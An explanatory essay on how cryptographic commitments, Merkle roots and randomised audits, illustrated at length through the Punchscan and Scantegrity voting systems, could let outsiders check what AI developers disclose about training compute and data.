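# Sealing training plans in advance: cryptographic commitments for checking what AI developers disclose about compute and data

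## What a commitment is and what developers disclose about training

A cryptographic commitment is a short public value that fixes a hidden statement, so its author can reveal the statement later but cannot change it. Cryptographers have used commitments since the 1980s, and the designers of the voting system Punchscan used them to run whole elections. Before training a large AI model, a company could write down what model it intends to train, on what data and with how much computing power, and publish a commitment to that plan. When the company later makes claims about the model, a regulator or an auditor could compare them with a record that the company can no longer edit.

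Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and reports that training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A year later, a revised document on its website gives 9 × 10²⁴. The revision moves the model below 10²⁵, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The first figure may have included trial runs, or an engineer may have found a double count. The company may also have wanted to be under the threshold. The evidence that would settle the question is in the company's own files, which it could have rewritten at any point during the year, so an outsider cannot tell which figure the records supported at the time.

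### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which usually start out random. The developer splits the training text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds them through the model in batches. For each batch, the computers predict the next tokens, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Each such round is called a step, and a training run has a great many steps. At intervals the engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they don't have to start over after a hardware failure.

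The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a model that uses all its parameters on every token takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, uses this figure as its reference case. By the rule of thumb, the model was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. A single copy of its weights fills about 810 gigabytes.

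Runs of this kind last for months. The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it sees economic reasons for developers not to go much beyond nine months. In that time, a plan written before training starts can go out of date, and the people who wrote it can learn what they would prefer it to have said.

### What developers disclose, and on whose word

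Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models, and their list is a good guide to what a disclosure can contain. On compute they ask for:

- the FLOP used in the final training run, and separately the total including experiments
- how long the run took, on how many chips of what type, and who provided them
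- energy, carbon emissions and water
- how the company divides its compute among its teams

The questions on data are more numerous. They cover how the developer acquired its data and the five largest sources of each kind: public datasets, records of users' activity, licensed material, text people wrote for training, and synthetic text from other models. They also cover how the developer filtered the data, how much there was, and which languages and subjects it included. Two more are about whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether the description is detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the dataset.

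In the example above, "training compute" could mean the compute for the final run alone or the total including experiments. A developer could report either figure in good faith, and a reader who sees only that label cannot tell which one it is.

Companies answer few of these questions well. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also rewrote many of the questions, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Some companies stopped publishing figures they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, reported a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, along with energy and carbon figures, but reported none of these in 2025. Stanford University (2025) also noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report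 for Gemini 2.5 was long delayed.

Published statements change as well. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 with a technical paper containing the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reported that the company deleted the line hours later, for reasons that remained unclear. There is no evidence of deceit in this case or the AI21 Labs case. Outsiders could notice both changes only because the earlier versions were already public, and they cannot notice a change to a training log (the records a run produces as it proceeds) that never left the company's servers.

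Even a full set of answers would rest on the developer's word. Wan and colleagues score whether a company has disclosed an amount of compute, so an accurate FLOP count and an invented one could earn the same point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that rules based on compute thresholds also depend on self-reporting, because no technical means of checking a training run exists yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly says that the self-reporting required by recent EU, US and Chinese initiatives does not remove the need for outside verification. But it says that some properties of a run, including the amount of compute and the provenance of the data, are verifiable now or will be soon.

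### Committing and opening

Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, compare a commitment to a padlocked box. One player writes a choice on paper, locks it in the box and gives the box to a second player. The first player can then no longer change the choice, and the second cannot read it unless the first hands over the key.

They also retell a story of Manuel Blum's that shows what the box is for. A divorcing couple who no longer want to meet flip a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the car. Whoever announces a choice first loses, because the other can then pick the answer that wins. So Alice picks a random bit and sends Bob a commitment to it, Bob sends back his own bit without concealing it, and Alice then opens her commitment. The two bits together decide the result. A developer that reports its compute only after a training run has the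 advantage of speaking second, because by then it knows how the model turned out and where the legal thresholds lie.

In digital form the box is one line of arithmetic:

C = H(statement, salt)

Here H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of text. Changing one digit of the input gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, or find a second input with the same hash. The salt is a long random value that the developer mixes in and keeps secret because some statements are easy to guess. Without it, an observer who suspected a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could hash that statement and compare the result with the developer's hash. Damgård and Nielsen treat such random choices as indispensable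 in any commitment scheme.

To commit, the developer runs the statement and the salt through H and publishes the result, C. To open the commitment, it publishes the statement and the salt, and anyone can run them through H and check whether the result is C.

The scheme must be binding, meaning that the developer cannot open C to two different statements, and hiding, meaning that an observer can learn nothing about the statement from C before the opening. Damgård and Nielsen show that these properties cannot both be perfect, that is, hold even against someone with unlimited computing power. Suppose that a commitment C to "at most 10²⁵ FLOP" is perfectly hiding. Then there must be another salt with which the same C opens to "at most 10²⁶ FLOP". Otherwise, an observer with unlimited power could try every salt, find that none fits, and rule out the second statement. But a developer with unlimited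 power could find that salt too, and then open C to either statement.

Popoveniuc (2009), one of Punchscan's developers, argues from the opposite direction in the dissertation *A Framework for Secure Mixnet-Based Electronic Voting*. If C has only one possible opening, every wrong guess an observer tests eliminates a candidate, so C has leaked information.

A commitment made with a hash has neither property perfectly. There are far more possible inputs than 256-bit values, so some inputs must share a hash, but nobody knows how to find them. This is good enough in practice, though Damgård and Nielsen caution that security proofs for such guarantees usually describe how the difficulty of an attack grows as the numbers get longer, so anyone who adopts a scheme should also look at what real attackers can do at the length actually used. For a training record that someone may open ten years later,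 this includes what attackers will be able to do by then.

### Committing to a large collection

Opening C reveals the whole statement. That is awkward when the statement is a dataset of billions of documents and the verifier (whoever checks the disclosure) wants to see one of them. A Merkle root solves this. It is a single hash that commits to an entire collection, built as a tree of hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give a precise version, which they designed for public logs of website certificates. With four items, d₀ to d₃, it goes like this:

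1. Hash each item with a 0 in front: L₀ = H(0, d₀), and likewise L₁, L₂ and L₃.
2. Hash the results in pairs with a 1 in front: A = H(1, L₀, L₁) and B = H(1, L₂, L₃).
3. Hash those two together: root = H(1, A, B).

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that d₂ was in the collection, it gives the verifier d₂ and two hashes, L₃ and A. The verifier computes L₂ from d₂, then B from L₂ and L₃, then the root from A and B, and compares the result with the published root. The other three items stay private if the developer has salted any that an outsider could guess. The 0s and 1s distinguish items from intermediate hashes. Without them, a cheat could present the pair L₂ and L₃ as a single item of data.

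Order also matters because swapping d₀ and d₁ changes A and therefore the root. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training runs, includes each item's position number in its hash, so opening an item also proves its place in the sequence. In that design, the training data and checkpoints stay in ordinary storage and only their roots go on a public ledger.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before training, a developer publish one hash computed from three others: the hash of a machine-readable description of the training procedure, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. This single hash fits on one line and commits the developer to the procedure, the full dataset and the initial weights.

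### What an opened commitment proves

If a developer posts C on a dated public register and later opens it correctly, the verifier learns that this exact statement existed by that date and hasn't changed since. A plan sealed before the run can contain a compute limit or an estimate, but not the measured total. To settle the narrow question of which figure the records supported in the example at the start, the developer would also have had to commit to its training log when the run ended. A year later, it could then have opened that commitment with the original log showing 1.2 × 10²⁵, but not with a copy edited to show 9 × 10²⁴.

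A commitment does not show that the sealed statement was true. An engineer could enter a compute figure of 9 × 10²⁴ in the log of a run that used more, and the commitment to that log would still open correctly. A data plan could name four sources and leave out a fifth. The developer could also seal one plan and carry out another, or seal several and open only the one that fits. Binding does not prevent this selective opening, because it only ensures that each commitment opens to a single statement. The verifier can guard against it only by knowing how many commitments the developer made.

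Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that their pre-training hash, taken alone, is "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". They also want an independent witness, such as a device that records the traffic between the machines in the data centre, because a developer could fabricate a complete and consistent set of commitments for computations that never took place.

Sealing a false statement makes it riskier for the developer. The developer must commit to it before knowing what other evidence will come out, such as electricity bills, chip purchases or a former employee's account, and cannot change it later to fit that evidence.

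## How Punchscan sealed and audited an election

Election officials can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, just as a developer can seal a false training plan. In December 2005, the cryptographer David Chaum presented Punchscan, a voting system designed to catch officials who do this. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and George Washington University then turned it into working software. Officials in a Punchscan election commit to every ballot, and to the procedure for counting it, before anyone votes. Auditors pick some of the commitments at random, and the officials must open them and show that the contents are consistent. The officials can't open everything, because the complete record would show how each person voted.

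### The two-page ballot

A Punchscan ballot has two pages, one on top of the other. The top page lists the candidates with a letter beside each name and has a row of holes that show letters on the bottom page. Suppose the candidates are Joe and Ken. On ballot 3, the top page gives Joe the letter B and Ken the letter A, and the holes show A on the left and B on the right. A voter who wants Ken marks the A in the left hole with a bingo dauber, a pen that leaves a disc of ink wider than the hole, so the ink lands on both pages.

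The voter then shreds one page, scans the other and takes it home as a receipt. The top page shows that Ken's letter was A and that the voter marked the left hole, but the letter seen through that hole was printed on the bottom page. The bottom page shows that the voter marked an A, but not which candidate A stood for. The order of the letters on each page varies randomly between ballots, so either page alone is consistent with a vote for Joe or for Ken. Officials can therefore publish the receipt without revealing the vote, and the voter can't use it to prove to a vote-buyer how they voted.

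*Punchscan* (Fisher, Carback and Sherman, 2006) lets voters keep whichever page they like. *An Introduction to PunchScan* (Popoveniuc and Hosp, 2010) requires them to choose before they see the ballot, because the cryptographer John Kelsey had found an attack that relied on voters choosing afterwards.

### From mark to vote

The officials use three linked tables, called Permute, Decrypt and Results, to count a vote from half a ballot. With two candidates, the arithmetic uses only 0 and 1 and a form of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0.

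The Permute table has one row per ballot, with three numbers in it:

- t is 0 if the top page gives Joe A and Ken B, and 1 if it gives Joe B and Ken A
- b is 0 if the holes read A, B from left to right, and 1 if they read B, A
- p is the hole the voter marked, 0 for left and 1 for right

The vote is then

v = p + t + b

where 0 means Joe and 1 means Ken. On ballot 3, p = 0, t = 1 and b = 0, so v = 1, a vote for Ken.

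If the officials published this sum for every ballot, the votes would not be secret. So they split it into two random parts, f₁ and f₂, that add up to t + b. These are called flips, because adding 1 turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The Decrypt table holds the flips, and its rows are in a different order from the Permute table's. The officials add f₁ to the voter's mark, which gives an intermediate value, and then add f₂, which gives the vote. They enter the vote in the Results table, whose rows they have shuffled again.

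Here is the full working for an election with three voters:

| Decrypt row | From ballot | Mark p | Flip f₁ | Intermediate value | Flip f₂ | Vote | To Results row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (Ken) | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (Joe) | 3 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (Ken) | 1 |

The public never sees all of this. It sees the mark on each numbered ballot, the column of intermediate values and the finished Results table, which reads Ken, Ken, Joe. Ken wins by two votes to one, and nothing published so far links ballot 3 to any of the three results. With more than two candidates, the officials use the same method but add shifts modulo the number of candidates.

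Using t and b themselves as the two flips would be simpler, but van de Graaf points out in *Merging Prêt-à-Voter and PunchScan* that it would be insecure. The published receipt already reveals one of the two numbers, and half the time the audit after the election would reveal the other, letting anyone work out the vote.

### The four phases

Fisher and colleagues divide an election into four phases, each with a meeting of the officials. At each meeting, the officials load published software from removable media onto a computer that has no hard drive or network connection, and each enters a passphrase.

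At the first meeting the software creates the tables, with at least twice as many ballots as the election needs. The officials publish the tables on a website with every entry hidden behind a commitment. Carback (2008), in *Security Innovations in the Punchscan Voting System*, distinguishes three kinds of commitment by what the officials will later have to open:

- One covers a single page of a single ballot, so that the officials can open the page a voter kept and leave the shredded one closed.
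- One covers a whole row of the Decrypt table, for the audit before the election.
- One covers an entire half of the Decrypt table, for the audit after it. The left half contains the links to the ballots and the first flips, and the right half contains the second flips and the links to the results.

The designers had to settle these groupings before the election, because officials cannot open part of a commitment.

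Before the second meeting, auditors choose half of the ballots at random. The officials open both pages of each chosen ballot and its row in the Decrypt table. Anyone can then recompute the commitments and check that f₁ + f₂ = t + b. Suppose ballot 4 has t = 1 and b = 1, but its flips are 1 and 0. The flips add up to 1 and the pages to 0, so this ballot would have turned a vote for Joe into a vote for Ken. Opening a ballot makes its secrets public, so the officials discard all the opened ballots, including the sound ones, and print the rest.

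On election day people vote as described above, and the officials post the marks from every surviving page online. A voter can enter the ballot's serial number on the website and compare the posted marks with the receipt. The officials also open the commitment to the page that the voter kept, so the voter can check that it was printed correctly. A dishonest printer who alters one page cannot know whether the voter will keep that page or shred it. After the polls close, the officials meet for the third time, run the marks through the tables and publish the intermediate values and the results.

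For the last audit, the auditors choose either the left or the right half of the Decrypt table, and the officials open it at their fourth meeting. If they open the left half, anyone can check that the mark plus f₁ gives the published intermediate value in every row. If they open the right half, anyone can check that the intermediate value plus f₂ gives the published vote.

Suppose the officials want to count ballot 3 for Joe. The first audit has made it risky to commit to wrong flips, so they commit to the correct ones and misreport the result. If they publish the true intermediate value, 1, and a false vote of 0, the right half doesn't add up, because 1 + 0 is not 0. If they also publish a false intermediate value of 0, the right half adds up, since 0 + 0 = 0, but the left half doesn't, since 0 + 1 is not 0. Whatever they publish, at least one half fails, and they go undetected only if the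 auditors open the other one.

### The odds of getting away with it

In the first audit, let there be 2R ballots, of which m are faulty, and let the auditors open R of them. They miss all the faulty ballots only if every ballot they open is one of the 2R − m sound ones. The probability of this is

C(2R − m, R) / C(2R, R)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Written out, this is a product of m fractions: R/2R, then (R − 1)/(2R − 1), and so on. The first is exactly one half and the others are slightly less, so the probability is never more than 2⁻ᵐ and stays close to it as long as m is small compared with R.

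With ten ballots, two of them faulty, the auditors miss both with probability 56/252, or 22 percent, compared with 25 percent by the approximation. With 1,000 ballots, ten of them faulty, the probability of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,070, compared with 1 in 1,024 by the approximation. A single faulty ballot escapes detection half the time. The audit can therefore show that a large number of faulty ballots is very unlikely, but not that every ballot is sound.

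Opening half of the ballots wastes a lot of them, but opening fewer makes faulty ballots much more likely to escape detection. Popoveniuc and Hosp show that if auditors open a share s of the ballots, the chance that m faulty ballots all escape is at most (1 − s)ᵐ. If auditors opened only a tenth, the chance that ten faulty ballots all escape could be as high as about 35 percent.

The second audit catches a falsified table with probability one half, however many votes the officials changed, because they can put all the false entries in the same half. A 50 percent chance of escape is far too high for an election, so the officials prepare several Decrypt tables for the same ballots. Each table has its own flips and row order, but all must give the same results. To change even one vote, the officials must falsify every table, and the auditors make a separate left-or-right choice for each. With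 K tables, the officials escape with probability 2⁻ᴷ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten tables and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty.

The auditors could instead use a single table and choose left or right separately for every row. Each changed vote would then have a 50% chance of being discovered, so k changed votes would all go undetected with probability 2⁻ᵏ. But this method can reveal how someone voted. In the three-voter example, suppose the auditors open the left side of row c and the right sides of rows a and b. The left side of row c shows that it belongs to ballot 3, and the right sides of rows a and b show that those rows lead to Results rows 2 and 3. By elimination, ballot 3 leads to Results row 1, so its voter chose Ken.

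In a large election the leak is smaller but remains. Row-by-row choices sort the ballots into two groups and the results into two matching groups, which, as Carback notes, halves the number of ballots that could be any given voter's. When one choice covers a whole table, any ballot could still lead to any result. Opening the left half of one table and the right half of another doesn't link ballots to results either, because the tables' rows are in unrelated orders. Popoveniuc and Hosp see merit in both methods, since row-by-row choices are more likely to catch fraud when it changes more votes. Punchscan uses one choice per table, which protects privacy better and is just as likely to catch a single changed vote as a thousand.

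If something goes wrong in the last audit, the officials can produce new Decrypt tables and let the auditors choose again. Carback adds that they cannot redo the earlier checks this way, because those involve ballots that people have already printed and marked.

### Where the auditors' choices come from

All these probabilities assume that the officials could not predict the auditors' choices when they made the commitments. If they knew which ballots the auditors would open, they could put every faulty ballot in the other half and be certain of escaping detection. If they knew that the auditors would open the left half of a table, they could put the false entries in the right half. The officials therefore have to commit before anyone makes the random choice.

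Auditors can throw dice, which will convince the people who watch. The November 2009 city election in Takoma Park, Maryland, used a source of randomness that anyone could check later. The organisers fed the closing prices of the stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average into a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short starting value into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, as Carback, Chaum and colleagues describe in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*. This sequence determined what the officials had to open. The organisers published their first commitments shortly after midnight on 13 October and used the closing prices of 14 October to choose the ballots. They published the final results late on 4 November and used the prices of 6 November for the last audit.

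One weakness of using stock prices was that exchanges sometimes adjust closing prices after the market has closed, so someone who repeats the calculation with the adjusted prices gets different choices. The organisers could have used prices from 4 or 5 November, which might have been more stable by then, but they kept to their announced rule of using the most recent prices. This was sensible, because anyone free to pick the day afterwards could have tried several and kept the one that gave the most convenient choices.

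### Ottawa and Takoma Park

The first binding Punchscan election took place in March 2007 at the University of Ottawa, where graduate students chose several officers of their association. *Punchscan in Practice* (Essex, Clark and colleagues, 2007) describes the election and how voters and poll workers responded to the system. The election is good evidence that people outside a laboratory could vote this way, but much weaker evidence about auditing, since Carback and colleagues report that the early Punchscan elections had no active auditors and that the system's developers were deeply involved in running them. Punchscan also had no provision for a hand recount, because half of every ballot was shredded.

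The team therefore designed a successor, Scantegrity II, which Takoma Park used to elect its mayor and city council on 3 November 2009. Voters filled in ovals on a paper ballot with a special pen, which revealed a three-digit code printed in invisible ink inside each oval they marked. They could copy down the codes and look them up later on a website. The codes were random, so they did not show how anyone had voted, and the paper ballots remained available for a hand count. Scantegrity II used a modified version of Punchscan's tables and commitments. The election, in which 1,728 people voted, was the first binding government election to use a system of this kind that also kept the ballot secret.

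Four city officials served as trustees, and any two of them could operate the system together. They committed to 5,000 ballots for each of the six wards and opened half of the ballots before the election. For each contest they prepared 40 pairs of left and right tables, and 20 of those pairs went through the final audit. By the formula above, a false count had less than one chance in a million of passing.

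The city's Board of Elections asked three outsiders to check the work. Two were cryptographers, Ben Adida of Harvard and Filip Zagórski of Wrocław University of Technology. Before the election, Adida found several gaps in the published documentation, and the team corrected them. After the election, both men wrote and published their own checking software, and confirmed on 9 November that the officials had answered every challenge correctly.

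The third auditor, Lillie Coney of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, checked the printing. She took about fifty ballots at random on election day, exposed all the codes on them and kept copies. When the officials later opened the commitments to those ballots, every code matched the right candidate.

About 66 voters, almost 4 percent, also looked up their codes on the website before the deadline for complaints. One complained that it showed an 8 where he had read a 0, and added that a less trusting person would have taken this as proof of an altered vote. Both cryptographers verified the commitments to the codes, so he had probably misread a badly printed digit.

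Carback and colleagues consider 66 checks enough to have exposed, with high probability, any fraud that changed the outcome, but they don't show the calculation, which the city's ranked-choice rules complicate. A rough calculation supports them for the mayor's race. The winner led by 1,000 votes to 664, so a cheat would have had to switch about 169 votes, and the chance that none of the 66 checkers held one of those ballots is around 1 in 1,000. The council races were much smaller, and in Ward 6, where the result was 138 to 61, switching 39 votes would have been enough. If the checkers were spread evenly over the city, about eight of them voted in that ward, and the chance that all eight would have missed the fraud is about 1 in 6. The hand count was better protection in a race of that size.

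The hand count also found votes that the cryptographic audit could not detect. In the mayor's race, it added 48 votes to the scanners' total of 1,633, because the scanners had not recorded marks made outside the ovals, which city law counts. The two cryptographers' checks showed that the published tally followed correctly from what the scanners had recorded, but could not show that the scanners had recorded everything the voters wrote.

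Takoma Park certified the result on 5 November based on the hand count, before the last audit had begun, so any failure in the cryptographic audit would have come after the city already had an official winner.

A programming error during the preparations also made the confirmation codes easier to guess than the team had intended, with odds of about 1 in 360 instead of 1 in 1,000. This slightly weakened the protection against voters making up a code to discredit the election. The team noticed only after printing had started, when it was too late to regenerate the records, so the election went ahead with the weaker codes.

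### What the audits leave to trust

Punchscan's audits protect the count much better than they protect the secrecy of the vote. Whoever prints the ballots sees both pages of each and can decode any receipt later posted on the website. The printing checks would expose a printer who altered ballots, but no audit can detect one who copies the letters and passes them on. Carback proposes printing and distributing the two pages separately and letting voters combine them in the booth.

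The officials can also link votes to ballots, since the tables exist for that purpose, and anyone who knows which voter received which ballot can then link votes to voters. Punchscan's designers divide this power so that no official can decode the tables alone. At Takoma Park the organisers set the threshold at two trustees because they worried that some might be ill or forget their passwords. They told the trustees that any two of them could work out which code belonged to which candidate. A higher threshold would have made collusion harder but increased the risk that nobody could complete the electronic count.

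The commitments themselves could also leak information in a less obvious way. The software derives the salts from two secret keys. Popoveniuc and Hosp acknowledge that the public cannot verify how officials generated the keys, and call this a potential covert channel. A dishonest official could try different keys until the published commitments, which are supposed to look random, carried a hidden message to an accomplice.

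Collusion between officials and auditors threatens the count. The random choice is meant to keep officials from knowing which ballots and which halves will be checked, and an auditor who tells them in advance defeats that purpose. Fisher and colleagues therefore insist that auditors be independent of the officials, and warn that collusion could also violate voters' privacy. Using stock prices to make the random choice reduces the danger to the count, because no auditor makes the choice and anyone can repeat the calculation. Stock prices don't help when a person chooses what to check, as Coney did. If she had told the printers which fifty ballots she would take, they could have printed those correctly and altered others.

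## How training logs differ from ballots

Punchscan's officials first meet before anyone has voted, so they can seal the tables that decode the votes but not the votes themselves. The tables correspond to a training run's specification, the written plan that sets out the model, the data, the procedure and the limits on compute. The votes correspond to the training log, which is written only as the run proceeds. A developer can therefore commit to the specification before the run starts, but has to commit to the log piece by piece.

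Random selection by auditors works well for training logs, as it does for ballots. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor picks a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. The developer commits to each step of the log as it happens. Once the log is complete and the auditor has signed its last entry, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check. Because the seed is hidden until then, the developer can't arrange false entries around the checks, and the published commitment prevents the auditor from changing the choice after seeing the log.

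Other parts of Punchscan fit less well:

| In a Punchscan election | In a training run | Carries over? | What must be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments posted before the vote | Commitments posted before the run | Fully | A public register with reliable dates |
| Auditors' random choice after sealing | Random choice of steps to check | Fully | A rule that the log closes before anyone learns the choice |
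| Decoding tables | Specification | Partly | Rules for restarts, and a way to commit to changes |
| Votes and results | Training log | Partly | Commitments at short intervals during the run |
| Half the ballots opened and discarded | A sample of steps repeated | Partly | Enough samples to find small changes |
| Voters' receipts | None | No | Records in the hands of someone other than the developer |
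| Serial numbers and lists of voters | None | No | A directory of chips and an account of their use |
| Exact count | Training repeated from a checkpoint | Partly | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Harmless opening of spoiled ballots | Opening of the specification | Partly | Ways to check secret material without publishing it |
| Audit before anyone votes | Review of the plan, checks during the run | Partly | Someone with the authority to halt a run |

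### One run instead of thousands of ballots

An unused ballot costs almost nothing, so officials can afford to use up half of them in an audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1's at $60 million to $120 million. No developer will train two such models so that an auditor can pick one to inspect. Even if a developer did, and falsified one of the two, the auditor would miss it half the time.

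But a single run consists of many steps, and a verifier can sample those. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud divide a run into segments at its checkpoints. The developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints. For a few segments, the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and checks whether the result matches the recorded weights. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. A segment remains part of the run after the verifier checks it, so the check uses up only the verifier's compute.

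Compute limits how many training steps an auditor can check by rerunning them, since repeating half of a frontier run takes half as much compute as the run itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which means at least about 350,000 steps. If 1 percent of those steps are false and an auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one step is false, the auditor's chance of finding it is 1,000/350,000, or about 0.3 percent, compared with a 50 percent chance of finding a single faulty ballot in Punchscan's first audit.

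A single fault can also do more damage in training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, whereas a faulty ballot changes only one vote. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests miss modest additions of data in a few segments, so the tests can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Sampling works better for compute limits, because exceeding a limit by a wide margin takes many extra steps or a much larger model, and either affects a large part of the log.

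### Nobody holds a receipt

A Punchscan receipt is a record the officials can't take back. If they post a different mark for ballot 3, the voter can produce the page. Few voters at Takoma Park looked up their codes, but the officials couldn't know in advance who would.

A training run has no equivalent of voters, because the developer assembles the batches, runs the steps, records the results and computes the hashes, and nobody else gets a copy of any of it. Requiring more commitments wouldn't expose an invented log, because the developer would write those too. Exposing one requires some evidence from someone other than the developer.

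A few outsiders hold some of the training data. A publisher that licensed its archive to the developer could ask for proof that the archive is under the Merkle root of the sealed dataset, much as a voter looks up a serial number. This would expose a developer that had left the archive out, but it wouldn't show that the developer trained on it. Authors whose work the developer took without permission wouldn't know to ask for proof.

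Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chips produce the receipts. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause it, hash the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store the hash where the owner can't alter it. The developer would later have to produce training records that lead to those weights. Nobody could guess those weights, since even a crudely rounded fragment of a large model has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values. The moments have to be random for the same reason that officials mustn't know which voters will check. A developer that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

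A sealed specification makes these receipts harder to fake. A developer that already has a snapshot might, with enough time and money, construct a false history that ends in the same weights. If it had to commit to its data and settings before the run, it would have to construct that history before the snapshot existed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also have the auditor contribute to the log. After the developer has sealed the specification, the auditor picks random items from the sealed dataset, and the developer must use them for the first training step. Every later step builds on the result, so the developer would struggle to pass off an older run as a new one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem in much cheaper research, where experiments are so easy to repeat that researchers may be tempted to register them after the fact. Its proposed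 template relies on a signed assurance that they haven't.

None of these substitutes is as good as a voter's receipt. Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find traces of tampering. Devices that record network traffic could also provide evidence, as could the developer's staff. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively easy to set up, but their effect is uncertain and depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Voters make better witnesses because there are many of them and they don't all work for the election officials.

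### Runs that nobody declared

Punchscan also limits the number of votes. The officials fix the serial numbers before the election. In the last audit, as Fisher and colleagues describe it, anyone can check that each row in the opened half of the Decrypt table leads to exactly one ballot or one result, and that each ballot or result leads back to exactly one row. The officials can't add an extra result without an extra ballot, and the poll workers' list shows how many people came to vote.

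Elections have a list of eligible voters, but no comparable list exists for training runs. A developer could seal a plan for a modest model, follow it faithfully and pass every audit, while training a much larger model in another building without sealing anything. All the evidence the verifier saw would be genuine. Shavit encourages responsible companies to publish hashes of their training records, but adds that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models as well.

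Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. One is to check that the declared uses of large computing clusters are accurate and follow the rules. The other is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. They argue that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will take the route with the lowest risk of detection. If a verifier would catch a false log 99 percent of the time but an undeclared run only 10 percent of the time, the cheat would choose the undeclared run, and better cryptography for the log would not raise the 10 percent risk of being caught.

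The nearest thing to a voter roll would be a list of chips. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world had the technology to make them. Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's serial number and owner, with inspectors who visit randomly chosen chips and read their snapshots. If a fraction q of all chips hold a snapshot from a forbidden run, inspectors who check n chips miss the run with probability

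(1 − q)ⁿ

which has the same form as the bound for faulty ballots. Shavit works through a case with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that took 30 days would need only about 1,300 of them, and about one chip in 8,000 would hold a snapshot from it. To catch such a run with 90 percent probability, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month. Shavit puts the total at 232,000 a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

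The staffing looks manageable, but a directory of chips would be harder to compile. According to Shavit, hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. Known data centres are easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that their operators keep a registry of the jobs they run and show that enough of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

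A legal duty to register would also help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that once registration of research plans is compulsory, a violation means either that the authorities misclassified a plan or that someone bypassed the register, which is itself a flagrant offence. If training runs had to be registered too, whoever found a hidden run would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, though hidden runs would be no easier to find.

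It can also be unclear what counts as one training run, whereas a ballot is a single numbered sheet of paper. For its V4 models, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different subjects, then combined them into the final models through distillation, in which one model learns from others. A specification for the last stage alone would leave out the specialists. Shavit points out that a developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. The proposed remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. However, developers have good reasons to start from an existing model, so the rule would need an exception for runs where the developer names the parent model and includes its compute in the total.

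### Getting the same answer twice

Votes are whole numbers, so they add up to the same total in any order. Chips round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right. Each addition gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If the chip adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

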